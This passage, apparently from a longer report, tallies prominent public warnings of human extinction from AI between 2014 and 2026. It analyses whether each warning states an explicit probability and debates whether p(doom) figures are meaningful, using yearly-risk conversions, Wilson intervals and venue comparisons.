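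Other outlets dropped the number altogether. The City AM headline *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* would get a 0. So would the summary of Brown (2026) in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, in which people in AI warn that the technology "could exterminate humanity within the decade". Without a probability, readers can't tell whether these people put the chance of extermination at 10% or 90%.

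Coxon's warning was changed in the same way when it was reported. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that some people in AI development believe it "could threaten human life" by the end of the decade. He had written that it could kill us all. The paraphrase could also describe dangers short of extinction, so a coder who saw only that version would have to exclude the warning. Another Fortune (2026) article published the same day quoted him in full and reported Hubinger's figure correctly.

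Some coverage attributed a probability to a person who hadn't yet stated one, and some omitted a probability the person had stated. These errors wouldn't necessarily cancel out in a large sample.

### Ten per cent by when?

Chen's change of date more than doubles the yearly risk, assuming the risk is constant within each period. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving ten years, its chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%. The same 10% risk over the period from September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year.

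The gap is wider for estimates that run to 2070. Carlsmith's revised estimate, from May 2022, is also "more than 10%", but it covers 48 years, which gives a yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/48), or about 0.22%. Both estimates are lower bounds, so the numbers below are minimums.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 48 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% within a decade | 1.05% | 10% | 40% |
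| Carlsmith: over 10% by 2070 | 0.22% | 2.2% | 10% |

On this assumption, Hubinger's warning is almost five times as severe as Carlsmith's, although a list of p(doom) values would show both as ">10%". Hubinger's claim is stronger still because it is about the death of all humans, while Carlsmith's includes futures in which people survive without power.

Nobody thinks the yearly risk is constant, though. It is zero before anyone builds a dangerous system, might be very high for the next few years, and might then fall if people learn to control the technology. Someone who expects all the danger to come between 2030 and 2036 could consistently give 10% for both periods. The table shows how much two identical percentages can differ in meaning, but it is not either man's forecast for a particular year.

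### Reactions and later figures

Politicians responded within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and that a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to ban superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators.

Critics objected both to the people giving the warnings and to the probabilities they stated. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job", but he had the length of time wrong and ignored Coxon's years at OpenAI. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the resignation less shocking than the replies from people still at the company. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that when somebody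 with Hubinger's job title says "10%", the public assumes it is an expert estimate, although nobody has a track record of predicting extinction by AI.

It is unclear whether the number made the episode famous. Earlier resignations over safety attracted far less attention. Lichtenberg counts 6.1 million views for Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. But Coxon's first post had no number either, and it got many times more views than Hubinger's reply. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had already primed the public, and that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it. Since Hubinger replied within an hour and a half, nobody can tell how widely the thread would have spread without him.

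People kept giving figures after the excitement faded. On 15 October, Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, put his p(doom) at 50% if someone creates superintelligence. Because this figure is conditional, it isn't necessarily more pessimistic than Hubinger's estimate. If superintelligence had a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and any doom it caused also occurred within that time, Irving's figure would imply a 10% chance of doom for the decade (0.5 × 0.2).

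Later that month Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave 5% to 50%, "depending on the definition of doom". He included all sorts of ways humans might doom themselves with AI playing some causal role. Legg gave the same range in 2011 because he didn't know the answer, whereas Aaronson's range depends at least partly on what "doom" means. Averaging Aaronson's range to 27.5% would therefore not give the probability of any particular outcome.

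Both new figures get a 3, and neither comes with a date.

### Testimony to legislatures

Witnesses before a legislature often give two warnings on the same day, one in a prepared written statement and another in answers to questions. It makes sense to code the two separately before applying the highest-code rule, and to note whether a legislator asked for a probability.

A Canadian parliamentary committee asked David Krueger, a machine learning professor who has put his p(doom) at 75% on a podcast, whether talk of extinction was a publicity stunt. In his answer, recorded on openparliament.ca, he called that "demonstrably false" and said the concerns went back decades, long before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. He described the heads of the companies as desperate because they could see that they were a few years away from building something that scared them. On its own, this answer gets a 0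 because it states no probability, though a percentage wouldn't have helped much in answering a question about motives.

Sam Altman's appearance before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 is a better example of how a warning can become milder in testimony. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a line Altman wrote in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That line is an extinction warning coded 0, because "probably" applies to the technology's rank among threats and doesn't indicate how likely extinction is.

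Blumenthal asked Altman about his biggest nightmare, suggesting that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus, testifying beside him, then said that Altman hadn't revealed his worst fear and that it probably wasn't unemployment. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Because this falls well short of extinction, it doesn't count as an extinction warning. Two weeks later, he signed the statement that explicitly named extinction.

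## Adding up the record by period and by venue

Of the 47 coded warnings, 18 state the author's or speaker's own explicit probability. Individuals account for 15 of those 18, and joint and institutional documents for none. Such a probability appears in 8 of the 19 warnings from 2023–2024 and 7 of the 19 from 2025–2026.

### The combined table

Books, papers and documents already have their own tables. The individuals need one too, because their codes are scattered across several discussions.

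| Period | Gave an explicit probability | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | None | Altman |
| 2020–2022 | Karnofsky | None |
| 2023–2024 | Bengio, Christiano, Hendrycks, Hinton, Kokotajlo, Krakovna, Leike, Mostaque | Hassabis, and two essays that only borrow a figure (Tegmark's, and the one by Harari, Harris and Raskin) |
| 2025–2026 | Aaronson, Amodei, Coxon, Hubinger, Irving, Kokotajlo | Altman, Christiano, Ibrahim, Marks, Wolfe |

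The count excludes David Krueger because his 75% figure has no date, and Lex Fridman and Eliezer Yudkowsky because their personal figures came up only as examples of what p(doom) lists contain.

Three people appear in two periods. Kokotajlo gave a figure both times, Altman gave no figure either time, and Christiano gave one in 2023 but not in 2026.

Adding the other venues produces the full count of explicit probabilities:

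| Period | Books | Papers | Joint and institutional documents | Individuals | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 0 of 3 | No cases | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 5 |
| 2020–2022 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | No cases | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| 2023–2024 | No cases | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 8 of 11 | 8 of 19 |
| 2025–2026 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 11 | 7 of 19 |
| All | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 11 | 15 of 24 | 18 of 47 |

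Three of the four warnings from 2020–2022 stated explicit probabilities, but all four came from a very small circle around the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy. At most, the figure shows that people in that circle liked to state probabilities.

The first period covers six years and has five warnings, while each of the last two covers about two years and has 19. People warned more often after ChatGPT, but recent statements are also much easier to find. Stephen Hawking's famous warning, for instance, was never coded.

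### How much the rules matter

Only 7 of the 47 warnings give an explicit probability of their own and specify the event, the time horizon and the conditions. All three explicit probabilities in books and papers are complete in this sense, compared with 4 of the 15 from individuals (Christiano's in 2023, Krakovna's, Coxon's and Hubinger's). Individuals give explicit probabilities more often than books and papers do, but it is usually unclear what the numbers refer to.

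Counting "non-zero" answers would also add two or three cases: Hassabis, Ibrahim and, on a generous reading, Altman in 2025. Counting borrowed figures would add four: *Superintelligence*, the Gladstone report and the two essays.

Three of the explicit probabilities may not belong in the count. Karnofsky's range may not be his own credence, Krakovna was estimating the chance of her own death, and *AI Survival Stories* may not be prominent enough to include. The strict count below includes Karnofsky's warning as one without a probability and excludes the other two.

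| Rule | 2014–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 0 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 8 of 19 | 7 of 19 | 18 of 47 |
| Add "non-zero" | 0 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 9 of 19 | 9 of 19 | 21 of 47 |
| Add borrowed figures | 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 11 of 19 | 7 of 19 | 22 of 47 |
| Add both | 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 12 of 19 | 9 of 19 | 25 of 47 |
| Strict count | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 7 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 15 of 45 |
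| Complete and the author's own | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 7 of 47 |

Depending on what is counted, accurate figures can be used to argue either that the field has moved away from numbers or that it has moved toward them. Including borrowed figures gives a fall from 11 of 19 to 7 of 19, while counting only complete probabilities gives a rise from 2 of 19 to 3 of 19.

The difference between venues is much sturdier. Under every rule in the table, individuals state probabilities more often than joint documents do.

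### What a small sample can show

Seven of the open letters and public statements discussed earlier, including three that don't count as extinction warnings, state no probability. Seven is too few to show that such documents never do. If one in ten did, a random sample of seven would still have a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of including none that did.

The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a small sample. Its formula is:

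(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the sample share, n is the sample size, and z sets the confidence level. The usual level is 95%, for which z is 1.96. If someone drew many random samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

For 0 of 7, p̂ is zero, so the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z² ÷ (n + z²), or 3.84 ÷ 10.84, which is about 35%. As a check, if 35% of letters contained a probability, the chance of picking seven without one would be 0.65⁷, or about 5%.

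The more familiar textbook formula, p̂ ± z√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], is useless here. Because the observed rate is 0%, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that seven letters are enough to establish the true rate exactly. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the formula is unreliable even with larger samples and true rates far from zero. When the true rate is 50%, its 95% intervals contain that rate 95.1% of the time for samples of 17, but only 91.9% for samples of 40.

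For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval. For 0 of 7, the Jeffreys interval has an upper limit of 29%, so the Wilson limit of 35% is only a rough guide.

The Wilson intervals for the main comparisons are wide:

| Group | Explicit probability | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| All warnings, 2014–2019 | 0 of 5 | 0% to 43% |
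| All warnings, 2023–2024 | 8 of 19 | 23% to 64% |
| All warnings, 2025–2026 | 7 of 19 | 19% to 59% |
| Joint and institutional documents, all periods | 0 of 11 | 0% to 26% |
| Individuals, all periods | 15 of 24 | 43% to 79% |

The intervals for the three periods overlap so much that the true rate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same, but the intervals for documents and individuals don't overlap.

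Even these wide ranges understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a random sample and this list isn't one. According to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from an American association of pollsters, a margin of sampling error applies only when everyone has a known, non-zero chance of selection. It doesn't apply to opt-in online polls or to a list of warnings that somebody happened to find. The intervals show how little a sample this small could prove even if it were random.

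The formula also treats the warnings as independent, but the 11 joint and institutional documents come from only seven organisations or groups. The Future of Life Institute produced three, and OpenAI and the International AI Safety Report produced two each. Counting each source once gives 0 of 7 again, and the upper limit returns from 26% to 35%.

Individuals influence each other too. Aird warns that many of the estimators in his database had probably seen one another's estimates or talked at length. Hubinger's reply to Coxon is an obvious example.

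### When the mix of venues changes

Individuals give numbers far more often than documents do, so the overall share depends heavily on how many of each are in the count.

Suppose 6 of every 10 warnings from individuals and 1 of every 10 documents give a probability every year. In one year there are 10 individual warnings and 30 documents, so 6 + 3 = 9 of the 40 give a probability. The next year there are 30 individual warnings and 10 documents, so 18 + 1 = 19 of the 40 do. The overall share more than doubles, although the rate within each group stays the same.

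The overall share can even rise while every venue's share falls, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If only half of the individuals and none of the documents gave a number in the second year, the total would be 15 of 40, still well above 9 of 40.

We can test the real table for this effect by assuming that each venue had its overall rate, shown in the bottom row, in every period. We would then expect the one book, three papers, four documents and 11 individuals in 2025–2026 to produce 1 × 1/6 + 3 × 2/6 + 4 × 0/11 + 11 × 15/24 = 8.0 explicit probabilities.

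| Period | Individuals among the warnings | Expected from the mix alone | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 1 of 5 | 1.1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2020–2022 | 1 of 4 | 1.3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 2023–2024 | 11 of 19 | 7.5 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| 2025–2026 | 11 of 19 | 8.0 of 19 | 7 of 19 |

The share of warnings that state an explicit probability rose from 0 of 5 in the first period to 7 of 19 (37%) in the last. The changing mix of venues could account for about half of that rise, since it alone would raise the share from 1.1 of 5 (about 23%) to 8.0 of 19 (42%). Most warnings on the early list come from books, and most on the later lists come from people talking to journalists or posting online.

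The share of warnings that state an explicit probability fell slightly after 2023–2024. The mix of venues can't explain the drop, because it hardly changed and the change would have raised the share slightly. The number stating a probability fell from 8 of 11 to 6 of 11 for individuals and rose from 0 of 2 to 1 of 3 for papers.

Excluding individuals, 0 of 4, 2 of 3, 0 of 8 and 1 of 8 warnings state explicit probabilities in the four periods. Outside the small group from 2020–2022, too few do so to show a trend.

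### More numbers, a larger share or a wider audience

People who say that AI warnings have become more numerical could mean that warnings now give more figures in total, that a larger share of warnings include a figure, or that the figures reach more people. Any of these can happen without the others.

More figures are in circulation, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes p(doom) as having evolved into a serious metric that researchers, policymakers and industry leaders use. But many of the figures are copies. For example, a table of risk assessments in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) repeats Ord's probabilities and the 5% median from the 2022 survey of AI researchers. The table presents Ord's figures as probabilities of human extinction, although he gave them for existential catastrophe.

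In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models one of the 2023 survey's questions about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 human researchers who had answered the same question.

Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The study collected more than 3,000 valid answers, since most models answered several times. That is far more figures than all the individuals in the tally have given, but the answers don't affect the share of warnings that include a number, because the models were answering a questionnaire. Chatbot answers also make it harder to trace where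 a figure came from, since a writer who asks a chatbot for the risk and quotes "10%" may unknowingly be repeating a survey.

In the combined table, the estimated share of warnings that state a probability is higher after 2019 than before, but the early sample is tiny, and a change in venues could explain much of the difference. The sample for 2023–2026 is larger and shows no clear rise or fall in the share.

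The table counts every warning once, so it doesn't measure audience size. Hubinger's widely viewed post adds only one to the tally. If ten other people had warned that week without giving a probability, the share of warnings that state one would have fallen, even though just as many people would have seen Hubinger's.

Studies of news coverage come closer to measuring reach, but they track how often extinction is discussed, not whether a probability is given. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks featured in 6.7% of the North American coverage of AI harms it sampled and 9.0% of the European coverage. These percentages compare regions and don't show change over time.

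*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared coverage over time and found that news about AI focused more on risk after ChatGPT came out, and that articles more often mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what they were. So warnings can reach a larger audience while becoming vaguer.

### How the tally could mislead

The biggest problem is that people were selected after the fact. Seven of the eight people with an explicit probability in 2023–2024 are in the record because they signed the 2023 statement and also gave a number somewhere. Hundreds of others signed it, and nobody has checked how many of them warned in their own words without giving a number.

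Removing the eight people who entered the sample this way leaves 1 of 12 for 2023–2024 and 5 of 17 for 2025–2026, which turns the small fall into a rise. The fall is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

Groups that someone else defined are safer to rely on. One of the three laboratory heads gave a figure, as did two of the five people with a code who issued warnings in the week of Coxon's resignation. Both shares are well below the 15 of 24 for all individuals, which suggests that the tally overstates how often people give numbers, although the groups are too small to show by how much.

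It is also uncertain which warnings count as prominent. Irving and Aaronson may not meet the requirement of coverage by two large news organisations, and without them the share for 2025–2026 falls from 7 of 19 to 5 of 17. Papers from 2025 and 2026 have also had little time to be cited, so the list may be missing some that will later look important.

The news test's possible bias toward numbers could also be large. Suppose 100 people warn with a number and 100 without, and the press covers 20 of the first group but only 10 of the second. Even a perfect count of the prominent warnings would find numbers in 20 of 30, although only half of all the warnings included one. If editors became keener on numbers after "p(doom)" caught on in 2023, the counted share would rise even if the people giving warnings used numbers no more often than before.

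Interviewers can create the same illusion by asking for figures more often. The count uses each person's highest code for the period, so a single explicit probability is enough. Someone who gives a figure half the time an interviewer asks for one has a 50% chance of having one on record after one interview, and an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) after three.

A better count of individuals would start from the published list of people who signed the 2023 statement. A researcher could draw 100 names at random, search for each person's own warnings in every period, and record whether an interviewer had asked for a number. Another random name would replace anyone who had never given a warning. If 20 of the 100 had given an explicit probability, the Wilson interval would run from 13% to 29%. Because the sample was random, that interval would be a valid estimate of the share among all signatories who had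 given warnings of their own.

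## Whether a warning should give a probability, and why many do not

None of the eleven joint and institutional documents in the tally gives its own probability of catastrophe, while 15 of the 24 warnings from individuals do. This difference would matter less if the probabilities were worthless, and some people who give them come close to saying they are. Axios quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, as saying that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

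### The case for numbers

A vague word can cause harm before anyone notices that people understand it differently. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff used the word "fair" in assessing the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) quotes an account that in 1977 General Gray, one of the officers involved, was still "severely troubled" that he hadn't insisted on figures, because he thought people had misread the word. Sherman Kent's colleagues and readers of climate reports also understood other such words differently.

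Stating probabilities also helps people see that they disagree. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the deputy director of the CIA put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts said 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). All of them could have agreed that he might well be there. With these figures, President Obama had a reason to ask why the estimates differed by 20 points.

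People who state numbers can learn from their mistakes, too. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 national security officials, mostly on factual questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't. Lower scores are better, so both groups did worse than someone who answers 50% to everything, which scores 0.25.

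The officials could get this feedback because the questions had answers. A forecast of extinction gets no useful feedback, so being able to score forecasts is a weak reason to put a number in an extinction warning. A number still lets readers see when someone's estimate changes, as when Dan Hendrycks went from about 20% to over 80%.

Numbers are also useful to people trying to prevent the disaster. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, argued that anyone working to prevent an AI takeover should know roughly how likely it is under different conditions, such as whether the leading company is three years ahead of its rivals. The commenter disliked "P(doom)" because it could refer to several different events. Joseph Carlsmith and Toby Ord gave similar reasons for publishing their own figures.

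### The case against numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments restricting AI based on extinction probabilities that nobody can justify to the people the restrictions would burden. They have no objection to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk with records of past accidents involving similar drivers, but nobody has such records for extinction by AI. As titotal notes, a trend line of deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. It would also cover only current AI, which isn't what people are worried about.

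Theory can sometimes provide a probability when there are no past cases to count. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no equivalent theory for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on what people do about them.

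That leaves personal judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster with a good record might deserve some trust anyway, but predicting elections well doesn't show that someone can predict extinction.

An ordinary track record might not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make around a trillion forecasts for the more accurate one to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

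The trillion figure is misleading because it applies only if the two forecasters predict different events, so that luck outweighs the tiny difference in their skill. If both forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand events would be enough. That is still a lot of rare events to wait for, and none of them would be human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some forecasting sites use a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who answers 0% and turns out to be wrong, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to lean high. (With extinction, nobody would be left to apply the penalty.)

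Numbers don't always communicate better than words. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own limit near 0.015%. Although they oppose such estimates, they used a number to explain what was wrong with Khan's. They would prefer warnings to drop the "charade of quantification", and they call the one-sentence statement of 2023 "admirably blunt", although they strongly disagree with it.

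In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King makes a more practical objection. King argues that most people find both explicit probabilities and extinction by AI strange, so a warning that combines the two is easy to dismiss. King points out that campaigners persuaded the world to take climate change and nuclear war seriously without building their case around specific numbers, and recommends sentences such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology" for general audiences.

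Jacob Coxon used nearly the same words in a September 2026 post that gave no probability and got 169 million views. That is only one post, and King describes the essay as "complete speculation". One commenter replied that if you only say AI is risky, people will answer that every technology is risky and we are still alive, which is hard to counter without probabilities. King agreed that probabilities are fine once the other person has brought them up.

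### Acting without a reliable number

Deciding whether to act on a warning requires a guess about the probability, even if the warning doesn't give one. Suppose a safety measure would do as much harm as 8 million deaths, but would remove some chance of AI killing all 8 billion people. Counting only those deaths, the measure is worth taking if that chance is above 0.1%. A government that makes this comparison and rejects the measure is betting that the chance is lower.

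Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". One of their readers asked why the policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Their test rules out a halt to AI development, while the reader's could rule out doing very little. If the risk is as unknowable as they say, there seems to be little reason to apply only their test.

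In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. He accepts that the probabilities for AI are imprecise and contested, but says that this is normal in risk management and that we have to work with rough estimates because doing nothing is also a choice.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that the cold could make its seals fail. They had no large statistical trials. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer. Rough judgement can be better than nothing, though the shuttle engineers knew their machine far better than anyone knows superintelligence.

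The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Better forecasts alone wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about which mistake is worse. Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack because missing a real one is so harmful, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. Price treats AI like the heart attack, so he thinks anyone who wants to dismiss the danger needs very strong evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor treat restrictions on AI more like a conviction, so they put the burden on those who want the restrictions.

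Price also considers the Pascal's mugging objection, that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. He replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny". This reply relies on the figures that Narayanan and Kapoor consider worthless, so his argument needs some estimate, even if not a precise one.

Some decisions don't require a precise probability. In the model behind *The Economics of p(doom)*, even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety, so someone who estimates 2% and someone who estimates 20% can both support them. *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, a forum post by someone working in the field, makes much the same argument as Yudkowsky and Soares, treating a 5% risk as more than enough reason to try to pause AI. But a warning that AI "could" cause extinction, with no number, doesn't show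 that the risk is as high as 5%.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants people to give more numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) asks readers to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible. One has a star and the other two are blank. If the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is certain to have a star, and as many as four could. Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief" and the 4/6 "Plausibility", and the gap of 3/6 between them represents ignorance.

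Someone who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 25% might mean two very different things:

| | Evidence for catastrophe (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks they know everything relevant | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Knows almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

In both rows, a quarter of the evidence is for catastrophe, so the probability is the same. The second person is closer to Hinton's "gut feeling", and readers would surely want to know that.

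Lohn admits that this method has its own problems. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If both are instead certain that the rest is safe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. The new numbers are also guesses, and 25 scientists who can't agree on one number are unlikely to agree on three.

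### Whether numbers change decisions

Intelligence officials have long worried that a precise number makes a guess look solid and encourages leaders to act rashly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with fictional decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. They randomly assigned people to read the chances in words or in percentages.

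In one version of the rescue, it was "likely" (or 65% likely) that the hostages were at the suspected site. If they were, it was "very likely" (or 80% likely) that soldiers could get them out alive. Participants rated their support for the mission and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

| Participants | Decisions | Change in support when the chances were in numbers |
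|---|---|---|
| 208 students at one military college, mostly officers | All three | −0.10, small enough to be chance |
| 199 students at another | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | All three | −0.45 |

The numbers made people more cautious or had no clear effect. They also made people more willing to wait. In the second group of officials, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

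Friedman and colleagues leave open why this happened. Perhaps percentages let people multiply the two probabilities. The chance that the hostages are at the site and come out alive is 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%, which sounds much worse than "likely" followed by "very likely".

It isn't obvious what this means for AI warnings. Numbers might make readers more reluctant to support whichever action they see as risky, whether that is building superintelligence or banning it worldwide. The experiment also replaced fairly strong words with matching percentages, whereas changing "AI could kill everyone" to "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" adds information. And Friedman and colleagues measured participants' confidence in their own choices, not their trust in the analysts, so we can't tell from the results whether King is right that numbers make a warning less credible.

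Using numbers did make officials less accurate in a second experiment, which asked people for their own estimates on questions about world affairs. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those of officials who chose from seven phrases, because the percentages they gave were too close to 0% or 100%. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers reduced the gap to between 6% and 11%. Much of the gap came from the worst forecasters, and the better half showed no significant difference.

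Phrases don't cure overconfidence, though. In Friedman's later study, statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

That study also found a bias that could affect p(doom) directly. Friedman asked some officials to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others to estimate the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie is possible, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a suggestion is true than why it is false.

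If this happens with AI too, people will give extinction a higher probability when asked about extinction than when asked about survival. For instance, one group might give extinction 15% on average, while a similar group gives survival 95%, which implies a 5% chance of extinction. Interviewers nearly always ask about extinction, so the published figures may be too high. A survey could check this by asking half its respondents about extinction and the other half about survival.

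### Threat inflation and possibilistic reasoning

Security scholars call exaggerated warnings "threat inflation". In *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear*, Thrall and Cramer (2009) define it as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They had in mind the American government's case for invading Iraq, and they note that many scholars find the definition imperfect.

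Disinterested analysis of AI extinction risk is difficult, and without a reliable estimate nobody can show that a warning exaggerates the risk. It is easier to ask whether the speaker is sincere. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes deliberate threat inflation from "genuine threat emphasis". Someone who believes the risk is 10% and says so is doing the second, even if the true risk is tiny.

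The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* explains why exaggeration is tempting in the United States. Many branches, committees and interest groups can block change, so people who want action raise alarms to win public support. This doesn't always work; Mueller (2018) points out that Americans accepted the threat of terrorism, but many remained unmoved by warnings about global warming.

Price quotes a 2023 Nature editorial which argued that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment. Anthropic's prospectus fits this theory poorly. It is the document in the tally most directly aimed at investors, yet it mentions existential risk only briefly and gives no probability. Securities law may have restrained its language, but if talk of extinction attracted investors, the prospectus would probably contain more of it.

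Both words and numbers can exaggerate a threat. Someone who privately thinks the risk is 0.1% can write that AI "could kill us all" and let readers imagine 30%. Someone else can state a hunch as "10%", and a newspaper can report that as "10% by 2030". A wrong number may do more harm once someone uses it in a calculation, because overstating the risk a hundredfold overstates the benefit of preventing it a hundredfold.

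The sociologist Lee Clarke offers a more sympathetic explanation for warnings without numbers. Clarke (2005), in *Worst Cases*, defends asking what would happen if the worst occurred, which he calls possibilistic thinking. He contrasts this with the usual view that it is irrational to worry about unlikely disasters such as nuclear meltdowns. Clarke (2008), in *Possibilistic thinking*, argues that large disasters are too rare to give us a meaningful distribution of past events, so it makes sense to think about consequences as well, "while not ignoring their likelihood".

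In RAND's study of extinction, for example, researchers asked whether AI could kill everyone in any scenario. But a government can't set priorities from possibility alone, since an asteroid could also kill everyone. Price's principle doesn't avoid the need for a probability, because even a very low threshold is one.

### Why many warnings have no number

These ideas suggest several explanations for the missing numbers, and they make different predictions.

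| Explanation | Where numbers should be missing | What the same person should do in different venues |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories disagree | Joint statements, especially those with many signatories | Give a figure alone, but sign statements without one |
| Institutions are cautious | Official documents, even those with few authors | Give a figure personally, but not on behalf of an employer |
| The speaker honestly doesn't know | Every venue equally | Decline everywhere, even when asked |
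| The speaker is vague on purpose | Wherever a figure would hurt the speaker's case | Give figures to insiders and words to the public |
| The argument rests on possibility | Works about what could happen, in any venue | Give a figure only when the argument needs one |

**Disagreement** among signatories fits the biggest difference in the record, which is that individuals give probabilities more often than documents do. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, gave figures of 65% to 80% on his own but signed *A Right to Warn*, which gives none. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that experts tend to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't, so a figure that suited one group would look absurd to the other.

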